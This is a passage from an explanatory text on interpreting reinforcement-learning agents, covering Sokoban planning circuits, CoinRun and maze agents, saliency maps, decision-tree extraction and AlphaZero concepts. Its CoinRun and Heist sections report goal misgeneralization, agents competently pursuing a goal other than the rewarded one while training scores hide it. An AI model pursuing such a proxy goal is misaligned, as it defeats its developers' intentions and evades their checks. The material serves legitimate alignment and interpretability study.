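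Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first is done, then passes it to the short-term channel.

Once the researchers knew what the channels represented, they could see from the kernels connecting those channels how one part of a plan produces the next. On the small board above, the process would go roughly as follows.

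First, kernels that read the picture of the board activate path channels near the box and the target. On the box's square, b2, both "box down" and "box right" become active. "Box right" also becomes active on c4, because pushing a box right from there would put it on the target.

Other kernels then extend these beginnings one square at a time. "Box down" on b2 activates "box down" on b3, extending the path forward from the box. "Box right" on c4 activates "box right" on b4, extending the path backward from the target. Weaker kernels handle turns, so "box right" on b4 also strengthens "box down" on b3, because a box pushed down from b3 arrives on b4. The two chains now join into a complete route, down from b2 and b3, then right from b4 and c4.

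Meanwhile, the "box right" chain that began on b2 has reached c2 and then d2, where it runs into walls. Obstacles produce negative activations in the path channels. The kernels that lengthen a path also carry negative values, so the negative activation spreads back from d2 to c2 and b2 and weakens the whole chain. An ordinary search program would backtrack explicitly, but this network removes a blocked path with the same weights it uses to build one.

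On b2, "box down" and "box right" now compete. Short-term channels for different directions suppress one another on the same square, so a small lead quickly becomes a large one. "Box down" wins because the target supports its chain while the other chain is fading.

The robot's own channels copy the winning route, shifted by one square because the robot must stand above a box to push it down, and compute the robot's path to the box. Four other channels isolate the direction on the robot's current square, and four more spread that direction across the board, where the output layer can use it. In this level the robot already stands above the box, so it moves down. When the next picture arrives, with the box on b3, other kernels erase the completed step from the plan.

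The network runs these processes on every square at once, for all four boxes, with several channels per direction, so the stages overlap far more than in this description.

This account also revised an earlier finding. In 2024, the team had reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search, meaning that it does not produce several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. They had probed for a stored value for each plan and found none. The network does hold competing paths side by side, sometimes only for a few rounds. The weights suggest that the probe failed because the strength of a path's activations largely takes the place of a separate value. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks an ability, since the network may represent the relevant information in another form.

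### Predicting what a change will do

As with the "V shape" label for Cammarata's neuron, correct predictions are a reason to trust this account more. Here the predictions are about what will happen when a researcher changes the network in a new way, and a correct one is stronger evidence if the expected result is odd. The Sokoban work includes several such tests, of varying strength.

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should make the network solve fewer puzzles. At each step, the researchers set the remembered values in chosen channels to zero and let the network recompute them from the current picture and the remaining channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Some of that gap could come from the larger number of path channels, so the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels,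 which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. The path channels clearly matter more, though the 10.5% drop means that the others contribute something.

The researchers also edited individual channels to make the robot choose another move, in 10,000 situations:

| What they changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels, robot's square | 98.9% |
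| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Robot-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for robot movement | 20.7% |

The two highest figures are the least informative about planning, because those channels sit just before the output and changing them is almost the same as changing the answer. The 86.3% is more important because it concerns the plan itself. It is only slightly better than the older probe's 82.5%, and the margins of error overlap. Reading channels directly improved the results much more for the robot's movements. The researchers attribute the remaining failures there to moments when the robot is pushing a box and the box's plan decides the move.

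The researchers tested their explanation of backtracking on a larger board, where the path from the target reaches a fork, follows one branch into a wall, and then switches to the other. According to their explanation, the negative activation at the wall causes the switch. When they made that activation positive, the plan went straight through the wall. They then made the same change in cases, taken from 512 levels, where a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The change preserved the plan in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. They suspect that negative values in short-term channels often come from competition between directions or from avoiding dead ends. This is plausible, but it means that walls explain only about half of the short-term cases.

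The researchers also tested competition between routes. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally suppresses the other within a couple of steps. When they removed the kernels that connect "box down" to "box right", both routes stayed active.

The researchers' most convincing prediction is that the network can be made to choose a longer path over a shorter one. The decoded method does not represent path length. It favours short paths only because all paths grow at the same speed, so shorter ones connect first. To test this, the researchers took a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares and started the network with both routes already drawn, except for the last two squares of each. The network chose the longer route, which arrived with the stronger activation. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short, it chose the short one. Someone who knew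 only the rewards and the network's usual play would hardly have guessed this, because each step reduces the reward and one would expect a trained network to represent the length of a path and prefer the shorter one.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The label is reasonable in a narrow sense, because the network compares possible paths and keeps the ones that lead to targets. But the goal they found was already in the reward, except that the network's version doesn't account for path length, and they found it on only one kind of board.

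Finally, the researchers used the explanation to repair a failure. The output layer only accepts boards of the original size, so for larger ones they replaced it with a small probe that chooses the move. The network could then solve some larger levels, but it failed on a 40 by 40 version of the level with the fork, because the plan faded before its two ends met. If each square passed on 90% of the signal it received, about 35% would be left after 10 squares, which might be enough, but only 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would turn 90% into 108%, so the signal would not fade.

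The real network is more complicated than this, but strengthening the kernels that update and maintain the plan still let it solve the 40 by 40 level without further training. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but in the appendix the researchers report success with 1.2 and show a run at 1.4 in which the plan is stuck in a loop while other activations change chaotically. The correct figure therefore seems to be 1.2. In a simple zigzag level, the repair raised the largest board the network could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25, but the plan still faded on larger ones.

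### What nobody can yet explain

The 21 unlabelled channels are the most visible gap, but loose labels may matter more. The researchers think the unlabelled channels do little, and disabling memory in all 37 non-path channels had only a modest effect, which supports this view. When the team tried to reconstruct each channel's activations from known objects and future moves, the correlation was 66.4% for box-movement channels, 48.0% for channels that combine directions and 40.2% for unlabelled channels. The method was crude and could not capture rejected plans, so the true fit is probably better. Still, the 29 combined channels make up about half of all path channels, and their correlation is closer to that of the unlabelled channels than to that of the box-movement channels.

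Two of the network's behaviors also remain unexplained. The robot sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on a second, and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but the account does not cover how the network decides when to switch. A tiny change, such as moving the robot's starting position by one square, can change which plan the network follows for no apparent reason. Someone who knew the whole account could describe how a path forms and still fail to predict which of several boxes the robot will move next.

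The explanation holds for more than one network. The team trained four more from different random starts and found path channels and similar path-extending kernels in all of them, and competition between directions in most. This agreement is reassuring because separate training runs can produce different habits, as earlier examples showed, but it may come partly from the network's design. The network's activations form a grid that matches the board, and its kernels connect neighbouring squares, just as a push moves a box to a neighbouring square. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* acknowledges that this makes the network especially well suited to learning to plan in Sokoban.

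Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a more conventional image-processing network that plays Sokoban, and in a DRC network that plays a simplified Pac-Man. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela's chess network, though in a limited set of positions. None of these studies traces the network's method through its weights as fully as the 2025 work does.

Language models are a harder case, partly because nobody knows in advance where a plan would be or what it would look like. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), researchers asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal before the model wrote it. In two of the models, the probes scored near 0.6. But the features they found did not seem to have the causal effect on the chosen word that planning would require, and the researchers think the models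 are unlikely to be planning in this task. The Sokoban probe for the robot's direction had a similar weakness, so judging either result by prediction alone would have given too favourable a picture.

Sokoban also makes the tests unusually easy to run. The rules are short, researchers can build a level to isolate any mechanism they like, and anyone can see whether the boxes are on their targets. Nobody therefore needed the explanation to trust a solution, and the only consequence of a failure was a lost level. The work makes more sense as practice for explaining systems whose answers are harder to check.

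Much of the work so far has been manual, which would be a serious obstacle for a network many times larger. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested how much of it AI agents could take over. They gave a group of six agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans, withholding the published results and disabling web access. They divided the findings of the 2025 study, which Chung had worked on with Bush, into 11 parts and had a language model grade the agents' reports. Over three runs, the agents recovered an average of 75.8% of the findings.

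The underlying models might have seen the original paper during their own training, which would inflate that score. Recall can't fully explain the score, however, because other systems built on the same or similar models recovered between 6.1% and 19.2%. The agents did best at finding probes that predict future moves. They were worse at using interventions to test whether those predictions mattered, and they missed that the network builds its plan from both ends.

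## Video-game agents that learned the wrong goal, and explanations that misled

The Sokoban network pursued roughly the goal its trainers had rewarded, but agents trained to play CoinRun learned a goal other than the rewarded one, and their training scores didn't show it. In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past pits, saws and enemies, and collects a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few routes.

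Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the level. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the hazards well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

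*Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. It differs from plain incompetence, such as falling into the first pit on an unfamiliar level. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the agent were following a fixed table of reactions to whatever lay in front of it. They count a case as goal misgeneralization if the path is more probable under the first assumption and the reward is still low.

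They tested this definition on a small grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while a random path from an unfamiliar starting point had a probability of 0.0674. The calculation becomes unmanageable in large environments, so for CoinRun the word "goal" describes what the agents did.

### Two goals with the same score

An agent that only heads right will bump into many coins by accident, so its success rate is misleading. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The researchers thought the small gap might come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, because it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving past it. Someone who saw only the 59% might have concluded that the agent had more or less learned to find coins.

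On every training level, reaching the coin also meant reaching the right-hand end, so the reward was the same whichever goal the trainers had in mind. More levels of the same kind would not have helped distinguish the two goals, and neither would a test on new levels with the coin in its usual place. The agents had an excellent track record, but only on levels where both goals called for the same behavior.

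Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents miss the coin far less often, and more random levels helped further. As a rough calculation, suppose an agent that only runs right collects 55% of the moved coins by accident. It loses the reward on 45% of that 2% of levels, which lowers its average score by less than 1%. A developer watching the average could easily overlook such a small difference, but it was enough to change what the agents learned.

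*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports the same flaw. The researchers removed it by spreading the training coins over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. But a little variety in training is not always enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach cheese in the top right corner, but the agents learned to go to the corner. As the researchers gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

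When the reward is consistent with more than one goal, the network's behaviour depends on which goal it learns more easily. In another maze, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, which left open whether colour or shape mattered. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour goals that are simpler than the intended one or that bring reward more often. This fits "move right" well, but nobody could have used it to predict that colour would matter more than shape.

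### Inside a CoinRun network

Examining the network before moving any coins might have revealed the problem. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had already examined a CoinRun network closely in *Understanding RL Vision*. The network received one small image at a time and failed about 1 level in 200. It output a policy and a value, which in this game estimates the chance of reaching the coin, with a discount for delay.

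To find which parts of the image raised or lowered the value, the researchers applied *integrated gradients* to one of the network's middle layers. This method raises all the layer's activations together in steps, from zero to their real levels, and adds up how much of the change in value comes from each one. They then grouped activations that contributed together and looked at the game images that triggered each group most strongly. They found detectors for coins, saws, enemies moving left, and other objects.

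These detectors explained some odd changes in the value. Once, it jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the character, crouching against a mottled background, for a saw.

The researchers tested the labels by editing the network, using a method developed by Nick Cammarata. Each detector corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, like the arrows in the superposition example. They changed the next layer's weights so that it ignored the direction for saws. Over 10,000 levels, deaths by saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while deaths by other causes hardly changed. A similar edit for enemies moving left raised deaths from those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. It also raised deaths from enemies moving right, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly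 because enemies can turn round.

The edited network must still have detected many saws in some other way, because the unedited network died on saws in 32.20% of levels when the researchers made them invisible in the game. Even so, the edit's effect is good evidence that the labels for saws and enemies are right.

The researchers did not edit the coin detector, though, and the published network had the same flaw as the others. On levels where the coin had been moved, it ran past the coin to the end of the level, although those levels came from a slightly different version of the game. The network could detect coins, and coins appeared to raise its estimate of future reward, but this did not mean it would go and get one.

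Hilton and colleagues had noticed part of the difficulty. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the value should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network can add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The two versions behave almost identically on ordinary levels, but a map of contributions would show the wall raising the value in the first version and lowering it in the second.

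*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a theorem about this kind of problem. When inputs vary together, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. The core of the proof is a four-line contradiction. Equally good models can differ in which inputs they rely on more, so a single ranking must be wrong for some of them. The researchers also checked the proof by computer.

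The value output is also an unreliable guide to what the policy will do. Langosco and colleagues compared the value for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The value was highest just before the wall, so an agent that followed it should have stopped there. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right. An investigator who had read the value output perfectly would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall, and would have wrongly predicted that it would stop there.

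### Varied levels and readable features

Hilton and colleagues could find readable detectors only in networks trained on many different levels. They therefore proposed the *diversity hypothesis*, that a network will usually develop readable features of a certain kind, such as detectors for whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect. A network trained on few levels can rely on memorised details, such as background objects that indicate how many steps remain. Training on many levels forces a network to learn features that work across all of them, and those are more likely to match categories people use.

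They tested this by training two networks on each of several numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated how many of each network's features made sense. The averages were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated readable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the ratings are subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one rater found 52.5% of the features readable and the other 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

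If it is right, it may also explain why the coin detector did not help in finding the goal. The network developed readable detectors for objects, whose arrangement varied between levels. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so training would not have pushed the network to represent the two as separate goals. This lack of variety would then have both caused the flaw and hidden it from anyone inspecting the network.

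### How a saliency map for a game is made

Saliency maps are a much more common tool than this kind of analysis. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) describes a widely used version for networks that play Atari games. The method blurs a small patch of the current image, runs the network on the altered image, and measures how much the scores behind its action probabilities change. A patch's importance is half the sum of the squared changes.

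Suppose a network that plays Pong gives "up", "down" and "stay" scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0.1. With the ball blurred, the scores become 1.4, 0.9 and 0.1. The changes are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.52. The importance of the ball's patch is half that sum, 0.26. Repeating this for patches across the screen produces the map. Other methods measure how sensitive the scores are to each pixel, or paint over a whole object with the background colour.

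Greydanus and colleagues found good evidence that such maps can catch some faults. They trained agents to copy an expert and added a row of pixels to the screen that revealed the expert's next move. These agents looked much like normal ones in play, but the maps clearly marked the extra pixels. The researchers also showed 31 students videos of one of these cheating agents and a normal one. Without maps, 11 students picked the normal agent as having the more robust strategy. With maps, 18 did, though the other 13 still chose the cheating agent or couldn't tell.

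In that experiment, the researchers knew what the maps should show because they had planted it. More often, researchers look at a map and then come up with an explanation of what the agent is doing.

### Checking the stories against the game

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 11 papers by other researchers and found 46 claims about game agents based on saliency maps. Of these, 40 tried to explain the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with a further experiment to test the explanation.

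They then tested three plausible explanations of their own by changing the state of the game itself, so the agent always saw a picture that the game could really produce. A blurred patch may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to normal play.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall. The tunnel appears bright on saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel somewhere else should be just as bright. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and the tunnel became dimmer when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

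They concluded that the brightness depended at least partly on location. This undermines the map as evidence that the agent was aiming, but it does not show that the agent wasn't. To settle that, someone would have to count how often the agent hit the moved tunnel.

The second test measured how well the agent played. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the saliency maps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. The agent might have been using the score as a clock to decide where to go next. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's performance, and the erratic ones severely reduced it, so the agent did depend on the score somehow. Yet the maps looked much the same throughout. The correlation between changes in the map and changes in reward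 was between 0.041 and 0.274, so the maps were almost no help in predicting which changes would hurt performance.

The third story came from observers who thought enemies in Amidar lit up as they approached the player. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its brightness, and moving enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on their brightness.

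These three case studies cover one type of agent, so they cannot show how often such explanations fail in general. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them. The Sokoban researchers worked this way when they checked their probes by intervention.

### A limit on what attribution can say

Better maps would not remove the problem entirely. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied methods that divide a model's output among its input features. Two popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, are *complete*, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the given input and its output for a baseline, such as a black image. They are also *linear*, which roughly means that if the features do not interact, each gets the share it would get alone.

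Attributions that satisfy completeness can fail to show how an agent would respond to a small change. Suppose the chance that a game agent jumps depends only on how near an enemy is. The chance is 0.2 at the baseline, where the enemy is far away, and 0.7 at the present distance. Completeness assigns the whole difference, 0.5, to the only input. In one network, the chance of jumping rises steadily as the enemy approaches. In another, it peaks at 0.9 before the enemy reaches the present distance, then falls as the enemy gets closer. The input's share is 0.5 in both networks, although an enemy one step nearer would make the first more likely to jump and the second less likely.

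Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens generally for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks. For every attribution, there are networks that share it but behave in opposite ways near the input. In the worst case, someone who uses the attribution to predict the effect of a small change to the input can do no better than guess. The team also finds failures on average over models, both in theory and on eight standard datasets.

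The theorem applies only to questions about what the model would do if an input changed. For these questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording what the model does, which is slower but is also how researchers discovered the CoinRun flaw. The theorem does not cover the blur-based maps, because their values do not sum to any particular quantity. It does cover integrated gradients, which Hilton and colleagues used, and this is one more reason to give their edits more weight than their pictures.

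### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the network with something people can read. A *decision tree* is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the ball above the paddle?", whose answers lead to an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for copying a trained network into a tree.

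VIPER first lets the network play and records what it does in each situation. A standard program fits a decision tree to these records. The tree then plays, and its mistakes lead it into situations the network would have avoided. VIPER records what the network would do in each of those situations and adds these examples to the records used to fit the next tree. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

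VIPER also trains more on situations where a wrong move would lose more points. The network estimates the score that each possible action will lead to, and VIPER weights a situation by the gap between the expected score under the network's policy and that of the worst action. If the two scores are 20 and 19.9, the weight is 0.1. If they are 20 and 12, the weight is 8, so the second situation appears 80 times as often in the training sample. On Atari Pong, this produced a decision tree that played perfectly with 769 nodes, each a question or a final action. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes.

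| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first tree has one question and two possible actions, and anyone can understand it. The second has 15 questions and takes some patience to follow. The Pong tree has 384, so a person could follow the questions behind a single move but could hardly keep the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls deep VIPER trees explainable but not interpretable, because people cannot carry out the calculations themselves. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER's trees are also not the best available compromise between size and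 performance, so they may be larger than necessary.

The Pong tree also had simpler inputs. It received numbers such as the position and speed of the ball, while the network it copied worked from images. A tree that tested single pixels would mean little to a reader, so someone has to extract the objects from the image first, and that step may itself require an opaque network.

Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted decision trees that a computer could check. They used a program to try to prove that the tree for simplified Pong never loses, but it found a counterexample. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree's perfect score over 50 games had not revealed this fault. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the program then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Lengthening the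 paddle slightly also worked. Each check took less than five seconds.

The original network did not make this mistake. The tree matched the network's score but not all of its behaviour, so anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have been wrong about balls near the edge. Bastani and colleagues note that they cannot rule out other mistakes in the network. If the tree plays well enough, using it instead of the network is safer, because the proof then covers the system in use.

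### Where these methods stand

Researchers are developing many kinds of methods for explaining reinforcement learning. Saulières lists 17 works that copy a policy into a decision tree and 10 that learn a tree directly, an approach consistent with Cynthia Rudin's argument for readable models in high-stakes decisions. He drew on 12 earlier surveys and found no agreement on how to classify the methods, so newcomers have difficulty telling which ones answer the same question. He also notes that the field has done relatively little work on counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to change in a situation for the agent to act differently. Of the methods for explaining agents, these are the most similar to the tests that exposed the faults in CoinRun and Amidar.

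Saliency maps remain in use despite the criticism. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandey (2025) applied two map-making methods to five kinds of agent to measure how widely each agent's attention spreads and how quickly it shifts. This small university project is not representative of the field, but Pandey treats bright areas as the agent's focus, an assumption also made in all 46 claims surveyed by Atrey and colleagues. Calculating the measures precisely does not remove the weaknesses of the maps they are based on.

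Other researchers have followed Hilton and colleagues in studying one network thoroughly. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes work on a similar small network that plays Heist, a maze game in which the agent must collect coloured keys in a fixed order before it can reach a gem. The researchers chose a small network because it gave them less to analyse, and they say the most important next step is to test their findings on other networks and games. Langosco and colleagues had already used a modified Heist to produce another wrong goal. They rewarded agents only for opening chests and trained them where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

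## Board-game programs with unexplained strengths and an unseen weakness

An agent in CoinRun could collect its reward while pursuing the wrong goal. This is hardly possible in Go or chess, because the rules define a win and training rewards exactly that. But people cannot explain how the best programs judge a position well enough to win. For years this mattered mainly to players who wanted to learn from the programs, since their results left little doubt about their skill. In 2022, researchers found a way to beat one of the strongest Go programs in almost every game, using a method that would fail against an ordinary club player.

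### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. According to Envisioning's short glossary entry *Move 37*, Go tradition strongly disfavoured such placements at that stage, and professional commentators first assumed the move was a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that one of the program's moves changed his mind about it: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

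AlphaGo attached two kinds of number to a move, one of which was a probability from its policy network. Envisioning puts this probability at roughly 1 in 10,000 for move 37. DeepMind had trained the network to predict human experts' moves, so the number estimated how likely a strong human was to play there, rather than how good the move was. The low probability confirmed that the move was surprising, which the commentators already knew.

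The other number was the move's value, an estimate of how likely it was to lead to a win. As Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, the value must have been very high to overcome such a low probability. The program estimated the value partly with a second network, trained to predict the winner from a position, and partly by playing fast, rough games to the end from that position.

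The search combined the two numbers. At each step it tried the move with the highest total of:

average value so far + c × probability × √(all tries) / (1 + tries of this move)

Suppose c is 5 and the search has already made 10,000 tries. A natural-looking move with a probability of 0.4 has had 5,000 tries, with an average value of 0.52. Its second term is about 0.04, so its total is 0.56. A surprising move with a probability of 0.0001 has had one try, with a value of 0.60. Its second term is 0.025, so its total is 0.625, and the search tries it again. If its average is still 0.60 after 100 tries, its second term is almost zero, but its higher average value keeps it ahead. If this continues, it ends up with the most tries, and AlphaGo plays it.

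DeepMind's engineers could print out a search like this in full. The printout would accurately record how the program chose its move, and a strong player could learn from it which replies AlphaGo predicted. But each line of play ends in a position that a network scored at, say, 0.60, and the search combines these scores without any explanation of them. To use the idea in another game, a player would need to know which features of the position made a fifth-line stone good, and the numbers apply only to this position.

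AlphaGo could also misjudge a position badly. Lee won the fourth game after playing move 78, which AlphaGo had also given about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, as Wired reported that year. The program's estimate of its chance of winning did not drop until several moves later. At the time, this looked like a rare lapse.

### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

AlphaGo was first trained on human games, so one would expect to find human ideas in it. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess entirely by self-play, starting from random moves. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used probes to test whether AlphaZero's network, studied without the search, had arrived at human chess ideas anyway.

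The researchers collected positions from 100,000 human games and compiled a long list of chess concepts. Some concepts came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they trained a separate probe on every layer of the network at many stages of its training. For comparison, as in the Sokoban work, they also trained probes on the raw board and on the untrained network.

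The probes found many of the concepts. Most became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps, roughly when the network's choice of opening moves also changed quickly. The longer preprint of this work, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues' *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that the probes for Stockfish's overall score reached more than 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers also fitted a simple formula that predicts AlphaZero's value estimate from the difference in pieces. Its piece weights approached the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five.

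Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached similar conclusions by watching games between versions of the program before he had seen the other results. The version from step 16,000 valued pieces crudely and lost all 100 games to the version from step 32,000. The next two versions differed mainly in how well they evaluated attacks on the king. The value of pieces also came before king safety in the probes and the fitted formulas.

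In all 12 positions where a probe most overrated White's chances compared with Stockfish's formula, White could capture Black's queen. The network had apparently taken the next move into account, while Stockfish leaves such exchanges to its search. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move.

A probe can find information that the network does not use, as with the Sokoban robot's direction, so these results are weaker evidence than they may seem. The researchers say that they measured correlation. Most concepts were readable by about the tenth of 20 layers and became no clearer after that. A few, including Stockfish's measures of threats and of material imbalance, became harder to read in the later layers. The researchers also used another method to break up the later activations without human concepts, and most of the pieces it found had no explanation.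 Human concepts therefore describe the earlier part of the computation fairly well, but much of the later part, closer to the choice of a move, remains unexplained.

The team also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts and compared the networks' preferences in the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest chess openings. After White's third move, Black has two main replies, which many experts consider equally good:

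| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

These are each network's own probabilities, before any search. Each of the four networks strongly prefers one reply, but they split evenly over which one. Chess theory can explain why the knight move is good, but the second network's strong preference for it probably comes from chance events in its training run.

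AlphaZero also developed its openings differently from people. It began by trying everything and narrowed its choices, whereas almost all the earliest recorded human games opened with the king's pawn, and human openings became more varied over the centuries. Kramnik told Doggers in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess* that the program seemed to find meaning in certain patterns that made little sense to humans, and that players might be missing something important.

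### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A probe can only find concepts that someone already has a name for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find new ones and teach them to people. They worked as follows:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. The ideas behind such moves were likely to be ones the program had learned late.
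2. For each position, they took from the search the line of play AlphaZero preferred and several lines it rejected. They ran all of these through the network and looked for a direction in the activations that separated the preferred line from the others at every step. This direction was a candidate concept.
3. They tested whether a weaker network could learn it. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final one on positions showing the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
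4. They kept the concepts that they could rebuild more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, and dropped another 27.1% of the remainder.
5. They turned positions that showed each surviving concept into puzzles.

A small example shows how the second step works. Suppose a layer has three activations. After one move, the preferred line gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, and a rejected line gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. A direction that counts only the first activation separates the lines, scoring them 0.8 and 0.2. The method favours directions that use as few activations as possible, so it would ignore the other two. The real layers had up to 16,384 activations. A direction had to work at every step of several lines, and this requirement made it less likely to fit by chance.

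The fourth step is the basis for calling the concepts new. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 and the human games 7,857, which suggests that AlphaZero's play contains something extra. But a concept that people sometimes use could also pass the test if it is better represented in AlphaZero's games. The researchers note that any new chess idea will be closely related to known ones.

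Four grandmasters then took part: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues thank them by name in their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each grandmaster tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions along with the lines from its search, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to.

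| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The last row follows the preprint. The journal version gives the final score as 7 of 15, which would be 47%. In both versions, all four improved, and their combined score rose from about a quarter of the puzzles to nearly half.

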